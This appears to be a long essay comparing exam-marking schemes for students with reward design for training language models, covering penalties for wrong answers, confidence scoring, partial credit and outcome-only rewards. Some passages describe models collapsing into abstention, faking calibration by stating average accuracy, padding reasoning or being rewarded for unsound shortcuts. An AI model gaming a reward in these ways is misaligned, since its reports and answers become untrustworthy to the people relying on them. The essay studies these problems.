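| Model | Ratio | Correct programs judged correct | Buggy programs judged buggy | All programs judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | Before training | 80% | 66% | 73% |
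| Qwen coder | 2 | 79% | 74% | 76.5% |
| Qwen coder | 3 | 45% | 93% | 69% |
| Phi | Before training | 74% | 65% | 69.5% |
| Phi | 2 | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| Phi | 3 | 52% | 87% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, both models found many more bugs but also rejected about half of the correct programs. Counting only the bugs found would make this result look like a success.

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend keeping the ratio somewhat above 1, but not so high that results on correct cases suffer. A developer who wants a lower reward can start with a higher one and reduce it once the success rate has improved enough to keep $pr/b$ above 1. They tried this on a harder version of the logic task, with a final reward that gave the untrained model a ratio of 0.92. A first phase that rewarded only valid evidence raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, which brought the ratio at the final reward to 1.07. Three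 runs that continued from there ended with honest verdicts on 78% to 82% of cases, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the final reward from the start.

The collapsed models' internal activations still distinguished statements that follow from those that don't, even though their answers no longer did. Bottman and Oblomkov found this using a simple classifier they had fitted to the activations before training the model. All their models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they ran many settings only once. The basic comparison between $b$ and $pr$ is simple arithmetic, but the exact points at which runs recover or start to reject correct programs could differ in larger models.

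### How models differ from students

A model trained to maximize average reward has no exam anxiety that would make it skip questions where guessing would raise its expected score. It can still respond poorly to penalties. Some models ignored stated penalties, and others abstained on every question.

Training also depends on how often answers are right, whereas students decide whether to answer by how confident they feel. With a threshold of 0.75, Yasuda and Taniguchi's physics students who were right 52% of the time on question 16 would average 0.52 − 0.48 × 3 = −0.92 marks, but those who were sure of a wrong rule would still answer. Training would push a model with the same success rate towards abstaining, as long as some of its sampled responses were abstentions. But the penalty depends only on whether the answer is right, so training would reinforce an unsound method that was right 80%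 of the time, which would earn 0.2 marks on average.

The greater danger for a model is losing a behaviour altogether, because GRPO learns only from the responses it samples. If a model answers one time in 1,000 and abstains otherwise, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain an answer that training could reinforce. In the logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 but fell to 10% by step 300, because the model still answered often enough to learn. With a penalty of 20, the model never recovered.

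Developers often add a second penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that this penalty gives weaker protection against collapse into never answering than simplified analyses imply. Once a model stops producing any answers, changing the penalty for wrong ones isn't enough to bring them back, because reinforcement learning has no answers to reward. A student who left every question blank on one exam, by contrast, can answer them all on the next after hearing that the rule has changed.

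## Can a report of confidence separate knowledge from luck?

Under a fixed penalty for wrong answers, students and models only decide whether to answer, and a lucky guess earns as much as a known answer. A grader can learn more by also asking how likely they think their answer is to be right. A student who knows the answer can say 100%, and one who picked blindly among five options can say 20%. But if higher confidence always earned more marks, everyone would claim to be certain, so the scoring has to give people a better expected mark for reporting their confidence honestly than for exaggerating it.

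### Why honesty can pay best

Under a proper scoring rule, people earn the highest expected score by reporting their true confidence. A common example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the reported confidence $q$ and the result $C$, again 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. A smaller gap is better, so the grader subtracts it. If the true probability of being right is $p$, the average deduction is

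$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Exaggerating or understating confidence therefore lowers the average mark.

The Brier score can't serve as a grade by itself, because a student could get a perfect score by writing an answer they know is wrong and reporting 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a right answer:

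$$C - (q-C)^2.$$

With an honest report, this averages $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so a better chance of being right always raises the expected score.

Suppose two students choose the same right option out of five. The first knows the answer, reports 100% confidence and scores 1. The second guesses blindly, reports 20% and scores 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The guesser could have scored 1 by claiming certainty, but a blind guess is wrong four times out of five, and a wrong answer reported with certainty scores −1. Claiming certainty would therefore average −0.6, while honestly reporting 20% averages 0.04.

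The formula also has a close connection to confidence thresholds. Take the rewards that He and colleagues' training ended with, $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, and suppose that a student with confidence $q$ answers only when $t$ is below $q$. Adding up the results over all thresholds and doubling them gives

$$\int_0^q 2(C-t)\,dt = 2qC - q^2 = C - (q-C)^2.$$

A single confidence report therefore replaces a whole series of decisions about whether to answer.

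Some proper scoring rules, when combined with a point for correctness, can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic rule scores a report by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Under the combined reward, a model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for the Brier score and for similar rules with bounded penalties.

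### Certainty-based marking

Few students could easily say whether they are 70% or 75% sure. Certainty-based marking, which the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin designed at University College London, gives them three levels of certainty. His slides, *Confidence-Based Marking*, list the marks for each level and when to use it. The last three columns of the table add the average mark for a student with a given chance of being right.

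| Level | Right | Wrong | Pays best when | 50% sure | 75% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Below 67% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | Above 80% | −1.5 | 0.75 | 2.55 |

The cut-offs follow from the average marks at the three levels, which are $p$, $4p-2$ and $9p-6$. The first two are equal at $p = 2/3$ and the last two at $p = 4/5$. A guesser who chooses level 1 gets 1 mark for a lucky answer, while a student who knows the answer and chooses level 3 gets 3. Level 1 has no penalty for a wrong answer, so nobody gains by leaving a question blank.

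In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, Gardner-Medwin (2006) examined 17 medical exams, each with at least 250 true/false questions and more than 300 students. He correlated the students' scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones. The correlation was 0.859 with certainty-based marks and 0.814 when he counted only right answers.

A second comparison makes it less likely that this improvement came from a stable habit such as caution, which was also a possible explanation with fixed penalties. The certainty-based score on one half of the test predicted the number of right answers on the other half better than the number of right answers on the first half did, with a correlation of 0.829 instead of 0.814. By the usual formulas for test length, adding a quarter more questions to the first half would give about the same gain. So the confidence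 reports carried some information about knowledge, but not much.

These students had practised with the system beforehand. Gardner-Medwin also raised the scores of students who misjudged their confidence to what they would have earned at the best confidence level, so that nobody could fail through misjudgement alone. Underconfidence led to adjustments of more than 2% on 18% of papers, and overconfidence did so on about 3%. Even after practice, cautious students would have lost some marks without the adjustment.

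Certainty-based marking could also help students learn by showing them which of their firm beliefs are wrong. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a first-year cell biology course in the Netherlands that had 13 computer-based practice tests. One group of students used certainty-based marking in the test on chromatin (the material that packages DNA), and the other used it in the test on DNA replication, so each group could serve as the comparison for the other. Students who were confident in a wrong answer saw a score of −6 on a red background and advice to talk to an instructor.

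Students did not consult instructors more often, but their median conversation lasted 110 seconds instead of 90. Of the 159 who answered a questionnaire, 43% wanted certainty-based marking in future tests and 33% did not. Only 23% expected it to improve their exam scores, and the exam scores of the 389 participants showed no significant effect.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each student used the system in only one practice test, and the final exam had just five questions on chromatin and six on replication. Students also usually worked in pairs or threes, so they often entered a joint confidence level and may already have been discussing their doubts.

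### Spreading an answer over the options

A student torn between two options can express this more exactly by dividing the answer between them. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, gave students at Georgia State University 36 puzzles from a widely used intelligence test. In each puzzle, students had to pick the missing piece of a pattern from eight options. Some students could back only one option, while others had 80 tokens to spread over all eight.

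The payment followed a version of the Brier score for several options. If $r_i$ is the share of tokens on option $i$ and option $k$ is right, the payoffs in the study correspond to

$$1 + 2r_k - \sum_i r_i^2$$

dollars. On puzzle 20, one student put all 80 tokens on the right option, which pays 2 dollars. Another split them equally between the right option and a wrong one, which pays 1.50. Two students put 10 tokens on every option, for a guaranteed 1.13, and a fifth put all 80 on a wrong option and earned nothing. Ordinary marking would have forced the two who had no idea to guess, and one time in eight a guess would have looked the same as knowledge.

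Students who could spread their tokens earned a larger share of the available money than students who backed one option, by 17.5 percentage points. This isn't evidence that they solved more puzzles, since the share of tokens they put on right options was slightly, but not significantly, lower than the other group's share of right answers. The payment rule explains much of the gain, because a student with no idea of the answer earns $0.25 on average by backing one option and a guaranteed $1.13 by spreading the tokens evenly.

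Petrova's article reports this study's finding that women outscored men. The researchers controlled for other characteristics such as age and employment, and women also did better when the puzzles came in random order instead of from easiest to hardest. Harrison and colleagues conclude that standard tests mismeasure women's intelligence because the tests ignore confidence. Their conclusion depends on treating awareness of one's own uncertainty as part of intelligence, which they argue we should do. A teacher who only wants to know who can solve the puzzles might treat that awareness as a separate skill.

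Proper scoring rules also assume that people care only about their average score. Someone who dislikes risk will spread tokens more evenly than their beliefs justify. Harrison and colleagues argue that this distortion is small when there are many options, but it is larger when people report a single probability, where it pulls reports towards 50%.

### Training models to report their confidence

Damani and colleagues used their combined formula as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter language model. After working out an answer, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and gave a confidence level. They trained one version on questions about a set of paragraphs, some with the necessary information removed, and another on mathematics problems.

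Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps. The last column below shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

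| Questions | Training reward | Right answers | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Paragraphs | Answer only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Paragraphs | Answer and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics | Answer only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Answer and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

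The Brier term greatly reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra analysis, since asking the answer-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on the paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on paragraphs had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for answer-only training.

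The last column matters more for detecting luck. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can appear well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help identify the wrong ones. The Brier-trained models did better than that, but they still ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

Later attempts had mixed results. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward left a 14-billion-parameter model's average confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 after more than 400 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned the training only lightly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training improved calibration but made models worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The models tried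 few different confidence values for each question, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. Fine-tuning the models to try a wider range before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and ranking.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger drop in accuracy on some tests. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 40.0% with answer-only training and 32.8% with the Brier term. That test has only 30 problems, and the averages over five mathematics benchmarks were much closer, at 57.4% and 56.5%. Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and calibrated confidence conflict when a model is overconfident, because making right answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence.

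One solution is to reward the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence, so that each reward affects only its own part of the text. This raised average accuracy to 60.8% and gave a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for the Brier term. Answer-only training reached 60.4% accuracy when the model didn't have to state its confidence.

The target for the model's confidence report depends partly on how many of its other answers to the same question were right. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, the target for that lucky answer falls towards 1/8. A teacher could get similar evidence only by having a student attempt the same question many times without remembering earlier attempts.

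However, Ma and colleagues score reported confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the target gives equal weight to whether the individual answer is right and to the group's success rate. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time, but can't tell which attempts are right, would do best to report 85%.

### Sure of a wrong method

A student who gets 1/4 from 16/64 by crossing out the 6s may be completely certain of the answer. The table compares this student with three others who also answer correctly and report their confidence honestly.

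| How the student got 1/4 | Confidence | Certainty-based mark | Answer and Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided both numbers by 16 | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| Divided both numbers by 16 but had doubts | 70% | 2 | 0.91 |
| Guessed among five options | 20% | 1 | 0.36 |
| Crossed out the 6s | 100% | 3 | 1 |

A report of confidence can separate knowledge from a guess only if the person knows they are guessing. A student who guesses the right answer and reports low confidence loses marks, but a student who reaches it confidently by an invalid method gets full marks and scores higher than someone who reasoned soundly but had doubts.

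With that certainty, the student would average about −5.95 certainty-based marks on fractions drawn at random from the 720. A teacher also learns more from a confident error than from an ordinary wrong answer, because the confidence points to a misconception instead of a gap in knowledge. But the teacher learns this only when the method produces a wrong answer.

Training can lower a model's stated confidence in an unsound method, because the Brier term pushes that confidence towards the method's success rate. If crossing out digits worked on 80% of the training questions, the model would do best to report 80%, and it would still receive an average reward of 0.8² = 0.64 for using the method. If the method worked on every training question, as it does on 16/64, the model would learn to report 100%.

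Models often sound certain when their reasoning is poor. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label more than 15,000 pieces of reasoning from 15 small models, about half of which also handled images. The text-only models' expressed certainty matched the strength of their reasoning in 95.9% of cases where the reasoning was sound, but in only 3.4% of cases where wrong reasoning led to a right answer. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, because GPT-4o judged both the reasoning and whether the certainty fitted it, and had seen the correct answer.

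A model's stated confidence may also partly reflect how committed it is to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares how closely confidence relates to whether the answer was right and to whether the model later stood by it or abstained. In 14 of 16 tests of reasoning models, confidence was more closely related to the later decision than to correctness.

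*RL-ARC* (2026) describes a training method that uses a model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could reveal a step in which the model has low confidence. But a student who thinks you can simplify fractions by crossing out matching digits would be as confident in the working as in the answer.

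## How do students respond when working earns marks?

A grader who sees only an answer and a confidence level can't catch a student who is sure of an invalid method. The working can reveal the method, but giving marks for it also gives students a reason to write working that looks right. Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald (2019), in *A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses*, describe how engineering students at Michigan State University do this. The students' aim is to maximise partial credit, and their strategy has three steps:

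1. Memorise solved problems from homework, lectures or old exams.
2. Match each exam problem to the memorised one that it most resembles.
3. Write out the memorised solution, with adjustments that make it look relevant.

The strategy works because graders often give marks for a "correct approach" without defining one. Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon (2020), in *Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes in Statics and Mechanics*, give an example from Cornell University. In some problems about twisted shafts, the main difficulty is recognising that the equations for balanced forces don't provide enough information. A student who never recognises this can still earn much of the credit by writing down some of those equations and some for the angle of twist. Henderson and colleagues found that some instructors take marks off for faulty reasoning that a student could have left out. Even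 so, a student who can't solve the problem has little to lose by filling the page.

Averill and colleagues base their account on informal classroom experiments and hundreds of conversations with students. This evidence shows that the strategy exists, but not how many students use it.

### No marks for fragments

Averill and colleagues redesigned a second-year course on the mechanics of materials to make the strategy less rewarding. They marked each exam problem with one of three scores.

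| Score | Solution |
|---|---|
| 100% | Right answer with complete, clear working |
| 80% | Wrong answer because of one or two minor errors, with otherwise correct working |
| 0% | Conceptual error |

An error counted as minor only if it was a slip, such as a misread number or a mistake in algebra, arithmetic or units, and the final answer was right apart from that slip. Graders first gave every problem either 100% or 0%. Students then used the published solutions to find their own mistakes and could appeal for the 80%.

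With $C$ and $S$ again standing for a correct answer and sound reasoning, the score is

$$0.8S + 0.2(C \times S).$$

Under the British scheme with one method mark and one accuracy mark, a student who uses a sound method but makes a slip gets only half the marks. This rubric is more lenient with such work. But it is stricter in another way, because $S$ covers the whole problem and students can't earn method marks for separate steps.

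A made-up example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose a student who has memorised examples solves one problem in ten and writes plausible but mistaken working on the rest. A student who understands the material solves seven in ten, slips on two and makes a conceptual error on one. If a generous grader gives 90% for a slip and 60% for plausible working, the memoriser averages 64% and the student who understands averages 94%. Under the strict rubric, they average 10% and 86%, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 76.

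The course also changed in other ways:

- Students could retake each midterm with new problems and keep their best score on each part. At first they had three attempts at each of four midterms, and later two attempts at each of five.
- Instructors set homework but didn't collect or grade it, so copying it earned nothing.
- Instructors wrote every exam from scratch and aimed to leave students a third of the time for checking.
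- Students learned to use the "Compass", a written guide to the steps for solving each type of problem.

The ordinary version of the course had graded homework, two midterms and partial credit for a correct approach. Three instructors taught the sections, with these numbers of students:

| Term | Ordinary course | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | Instructor X: 53 | Instructor Y: 40; Instructor Z: 60 |
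| Autumn 2017 | Instructor X: 107 | Instructor Y: 86 |
| Spring 2018 | None | Instructor Z: 125 |
| Autumn 2018 | None | Instructor X: 100; Instructor Y: 91 |

The research team wrote a final exam each term and marked every student's answers with the strict rubric. Out of 100 points, average scores were about 15 to 30 points higher in the new course than in the ordinary one. When Instructor X switched to the new course, the average was 19 to 25 points higher than in that instructor's earlier sections, so a difference in teaching ability can't easily explain the result.

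The rubric's contribution is much harder to determine. Students in the new course sat up to ten or twelve midterms instead of two, and the final had a similar structure to those midterms, so the extra practice could have raised their scores under any rubric. They also had the Compass and advice on how to study, though fewer lectures.

The marking of the final also complicates the comparison. Students in the ordinary course had worked for partial credit all term, but the team marked their finals by a rule that gave them no credit when they made a conceptual error. Averill and colleagues observe that students usually need a few low scores before they realise what the rubric requires. Part of the gap may therefore exist because these students were unfamiliar with the standard and, for example, not in the habit of checking their answers, rather than because they knew less mechanics. The researchers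 advise against introducing the stricter rubric without the other changes.

A follow-up in dynamics, the study of forces and motion, has similar weaknesses. *A New Assessment Model, Modified for Use in Dynamics* (Recktenwald, Bush and Averill, 2020) compared two sections on the only exam problem given to both. In the new course, 68.5% of 89 students solved it completely or with only minor errors, against 27.1% of 85 students in the ordinary course. Much of the difference arose in the first step, drawing a diagram of the forces, which 95.5% of students in the new course and 48.2% in the ordinary course did correctly.

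Ordinary marking gave students little reason to perfect these diagrams, since they could leave out one force and still earn 90% of the marks. But the new section's instructor had also given the diagrams special emphasis, and that section's students had earned grades about a third of a standard deviation higher in earlier mechanics courses.

### A smaller difference at Cornell

Ritz and colleagues tried a similar course at Cornell in autumn 2019. They marked the same final exam both ways, which separates the effect of the course from the effect of the marking rule.

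| How they marked the final | New course (93 students) | Ordinary course (114 students) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 67.5 | 63.9 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| Strict rubric | 51.5 | 46.0 | 5.5 | 0.051 |

Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1 to 8 points with partial credit and 0 to 11 points with the strict rubric. So the new course may have helped a little at Cornell, but a gain of 15 points or more is unlikely. A short test of concepts in statics, the study of forces in balance, also showed no significant difference.

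Switching to the strict rubric lowered the average by 16.0 points in the new course and 17.9 in the ordinary one, so it widened the gap by only about 2 points. However, only the partial-credit marks counted towards grades, so neither group had a reason to write their finals with the strict rubric in mind. At Michigan State, the students in the new course had worked under the strict rubric all term and took a final marked with it.

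The Cornell sections also had different instructors, an experienced one for the new course and a novice for the ordinary one, which would tend to favour the new course. Students knew about the experiment and could change sections if their timetables allowed, although the two sections' average grades before the course were almost identical (3.35 and 3.36 out of 4).

Several differences in design could explain why Michigan State saw a larger gain:

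| | Michigan State | Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| Midterms | Four or five | Two |
| First midterm | Second or third week | Sixth week |
| Retakes | Whole exam, at least a week later | Only some parts, with all three versions within eight days |
| Homework | Ungraded | Written homework ungraded, online homework graded |
| Content | Mechanics of materials | Statics and mechanics of materials together |

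Ritz and colleagues think the smaller number of exams is the main reason. Students who get their first strict mark in the sixth week have little time to change how they study. But Kuchnicki and Kiefer (2017) found in *Frequency of Exams and Student Performance in Solid Mechanics Courses* that final exam results were similar regardless of the number of midterms, so more exams may not be enough by themselves. The Compass could also have mattered, since Ritz and colleagues don't list it among the parts they carried over. Neither university changed only the rubric, so its separate effect is unknown.

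In surveys at Cornell midway through the term, students in the new course reported spending 2.6 hours a week on homework, compared with 4.3 hours in the ordinary course. They reported slightly more time on other study, 2.3 hours compared with 1.7. Overall, they worked about an hour less each week but did at least as well on the final exam.

Five students volunteered that they now finished practice problems, where before they might have stopped when a solution was nearly done. One wrote, "I am scared so I study more." Others put off the ungraded homework until the week before the exam and then did it with the solutions open. Some students also took advantage of the new rules by spending the first sitting on the part of the exam they couldn't retake and leaving the rest for later versions.

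Students also need time to respond to a stricter standard. In *Collaborative Research*, Elby reports preliminary interviews from a University of Maryland project that uses the Michigan State scheme. Students who were keeping up with their courses became less anxious and studied more for understanding. Those with several jobs or who were struggling elsewhere changed their habits little, because they had no time for appeals and retakes. Students who are already doing reasonably well could therefore benefit most from a strict rubric.

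### Marks for copied homework

Homework can show more working than an exam, but students can copy it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, counting homework toward the grade encouraged study only if copying didn't raise the homework score too quickly.

In *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds* (2010), David Palazzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how much students copied online homework in physics courses. They assumed an answer was copied if the student submitted it too soon after opening the problem to have read it and typed the answer. They found about 50% more copying this way than students admitted in an anonymous survey.

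Students who copied more than 30% of their problems failed over three times as often as the rest, although the two groups started with equal ability in mathematics and physics. Copying problems that needed algebra was associated with scores two letter grades lower on similar problems on the final exam, but not with lower marks on conceptual questions.

These are correlations. Two nights before a deadline, frequent copiers had done about 15% of the assignment, while students who copied little had done about half, so poor planning could have led to both the copying and the low marks. But students who neglected the whole course would probably do worse on conceptual questions too, so the pattern gives some support to the view that copiers got lower marks because they missed the practice.

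The paper *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying* reports that most students copied less than 10% of their problems. Over three years, copying at MIT fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. The largest drop came when one course replaced lectures with smaller, more interactive classes. In another course, copying halved after MIT changed the software to make copying harder and replaced pass-or-no-record grading with letter grades.

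Copying has become easier since then. Palazzo said students took about three weeks to establish their copying networks, whereas a chatbot can now write a full solution immediately. If a teacher can't tell who did the working, homework marks may mainly reward access to a good solution.

### Paying for effort or results

Economists have tested paying pupils for inputs, such as reading, and for outputs, such as test scores. Paying for inputs resembles giving marks for working, though it rewards effort rather than sound reasoning. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports randomised trials in three American cities, with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on tests that pupils were not paid for.

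| City and school year | What earned money | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd grade | $2 for each book, after passing a quiz on it | +0.012 | +0.079 |
| New York, 4th grade | Up to $25 for each of ten tests | −0.026 | +0.062 |
| New York, 7th grade | Up to $50 for each of ten tests | +0.004 | −0.031 |
| Chicago, 9th grade | Up to $50 for each grade in five courses, every five weeks | −0.006 | −0.010 |

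None of these effects is statistically significant. But Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of at least 0.15 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller gains that were worth the modest cost.

The Dallas average combines two groups with different results. Reading scores rose by a statistically significant 0.17 standard deviations among pupils who took the test in English, and fell by 0.12, which wasn't significant, among those who took it in Spanish. The 2010 version of *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* concluded that paying for inputs works and paying for outputs doesn't. By 2011 Fryer called the comparison between cities speculative, with good reason, since the pupils' ages, the payments and the tests all differed.

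Interviews in New York suggest that one reason paying for scores might fail is that pupils don't know how to learn more. Pupils were excited about the money, but when researchers asked them how they could earn more, they talked about reading the questions carefully or checking that they had entered answers correctly. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. The researchers closely followed only a dozen pupils and their families, along with ten classrooms, so this explanation is possible but untested.

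*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016) reports later trials that examined what happens to work that earns nothing. In Houston, fifth-grade pupils earned $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered in a computer program, with a test to confirm mastery. Parents also received $2 per objective, and both parents and teachers could earn money for attending meetings about the child. Teachers could also earn bonuses for test results. The trial had 25 schools with payments and 25 without.

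Pupils in the paid schools mastered about two and a half times as many objectives. Their scores on the state mathematics test rose by 0.076 standard deviations, while their reading scores fell by 0.039. The drop in reading isn't statistically significant, but the 2012 working paper on the Houston trial includes a statistically significant estimate of −0.084. On a separate national test, science scores fell by 0.085 and social studies scores by 0.055, both statistically significant, and mathematics scores showed no detectable gain.

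The working paper explains how paying for one subject can harm another. Let $e_M$ and $e_R$ be a pupil's effort in mathematics and reading. Each unit of effort adds $\alpha$ to the result in its subject, and each point of the result earns a reward $b$. The cost of effort is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_M e_M^2 + c_R e_R^2\right) + \delta e_M e_R,$$

where a positive $\delta$ means that effort in one subject makes effort in the other more tiring. If the pupil knows how effort affects results, the best amount of effort in reading is

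$$e_R = \frac{c_M \alpha_R b_R - \delta \alpha_M b_M}{c_M c_R - \delta^2}.$$

Raising the reward for mathematics, $b_M$, therefore lowers effort in reading. Suppose every $\alpha$, $b$ and $c$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5. The pupil then puts 0.67 units of effort into each subject. If the reward for mathematics rises to 1.5, effort in mathematics doubles to 1.33 and effort in reading halves to 0.33. The same problem can arise within one exam if pupils earn marks for neat diagrams and so spend less time thinking about the question.

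In Houston, the harm was mostly to pupils who had been struggling. Pupils in the top fifth of earlier mathematics scores improved in mathematics and did no worse in other subjects. Pupils in the bottom fifth also mastered more objectives, but their mathematics scores didn't improve, and their results in the unpaid subjects fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Two years after the payments ended, those results were still 0.14 standard deviations lower.

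For weaker pupils, passing more of the paid tests didn't lead to better results on a broader mathematics exam. One reason may be that only 105 of the 152 objectives matched the state's standards. Another may be that pupils passed small, separate tasks without learning to combine them.

Paying for several things at once had better results in Washington, DC, where Fryer and colleagues paid middle-school pupils for attendance, good behaviour, short tests and two other measures that each school chose. Reading scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations a year and mathematics scores by 0.14. When the researchers allowed for similarities between pupils at the same school, the results over both years fell just short of statistical significance. The two trials took place in different cities with pupils of different ages, so the number of paid tasks may not explain why only Houston saw losses.

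### Working that is hard to imitate

Automated essay grading provides an extreme case of writing that earns marks without showing any understanding. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, and a group of students built the Babel Generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical essay full of long words that makes no sense. Automated graders gave these essays high marks because they rewarded features that often accompany good writing, such as length and varied vocabulary, whether or not the argument made sense. Perelman wanted to expose this weakness, so his experiment shows that students could get high marks for nonsense, not how many of them write it. Language models can similarly pad their reasoning when a reward favours steps that look good.

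Together, the classroom studies suggest that credit for working helps when students can't easily imitate the working without understanding it. A memorised solution doesn't help much with a new problem if only a complete solution earns marks. In Dallas, pupils earned money for reading a book only if they passed a quiz on it in the library, with one attempt allowed, so they couldn't just claim to have read it. Students can much more easily copy homework or fill a page with loosely relevant equations without understanding the material.

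None of these studies tested that explanation directly. A better test would give two randomly chosen groups the same teaching, exams and rubric, but show only one group problems closely resembling the exam's beforehand. If the explanation is right, marks for working should encourage understanding more in the group that had not seen similar problems.

Teachers also have to put in effort to make students' written working hard to imitate. At Michigan State, instructors had to write a new exam in most weeks of the term, and Averill and colleagues warn that this could discourage younger lecturers from trying the scheme. Strict marking was quick, however. At Cornell, one professor and one assistant marked more than 100 exams in under two hours, because they only had to decide whether each solution was fully correct and left students to find their own mistakes.

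## Does rewarding only the final answer teach a model to reason soundly?

Rewarding only the final answer can indirectly favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. It also gives a model no incentive to write working that merely looks right.

### The argument from success rates

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO. Suppose that a share $s$ of a model's solutions to a question are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound ones with probability $\beta$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward in a large group is

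$$\mu = s\alpha + (1-s)\beta,$$

and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

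Suppose 20% of solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

| Solution | Share of all solutions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound | 18% | +1.18 |
| Right answer, unsound | 24% | +1.18 |
| Wrong answer, sound method | 2% | −0.85 |
| Wrong answer, unsound | 56% | −0.85 |

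Sound solutions get an average advantage of +0.97 and unsound ones −0.24. Yet 57% of the right answers are false positives, reached by unsound reasoning, and training discourages such reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer. If the share of sound solutions rose to 80% and each kind's success rate stayed the same, false positives would fall to 8% of right answers.

The proof compares averages, which can hide an unsound method that works unusually well. Suppose 5% of all solutions use a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, while the other unsound solutions do badly enough to keep the unsound average at 0.3. The shortcut then gets an average advantage of +1.07, so training favours it even more than sound reasoning. The same would happen if the training set contained only fractions like 16/64, where crossing out the matching digits always gives the right answer and a model that divides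 properly sometimes makes mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce unsound reasoning.

### Early evidence from school mathematics

Researchers at DeepMind compared rewarding answers with training on reasoning before GRPO existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, the model attempted each problem 96 times and learned to imitate the attempts that ended in the right answer. In another, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Keeping only the attempts with right answers also favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning succeeds more often. In the example above, it would raise the share of sound solutions from 20% to 43%.

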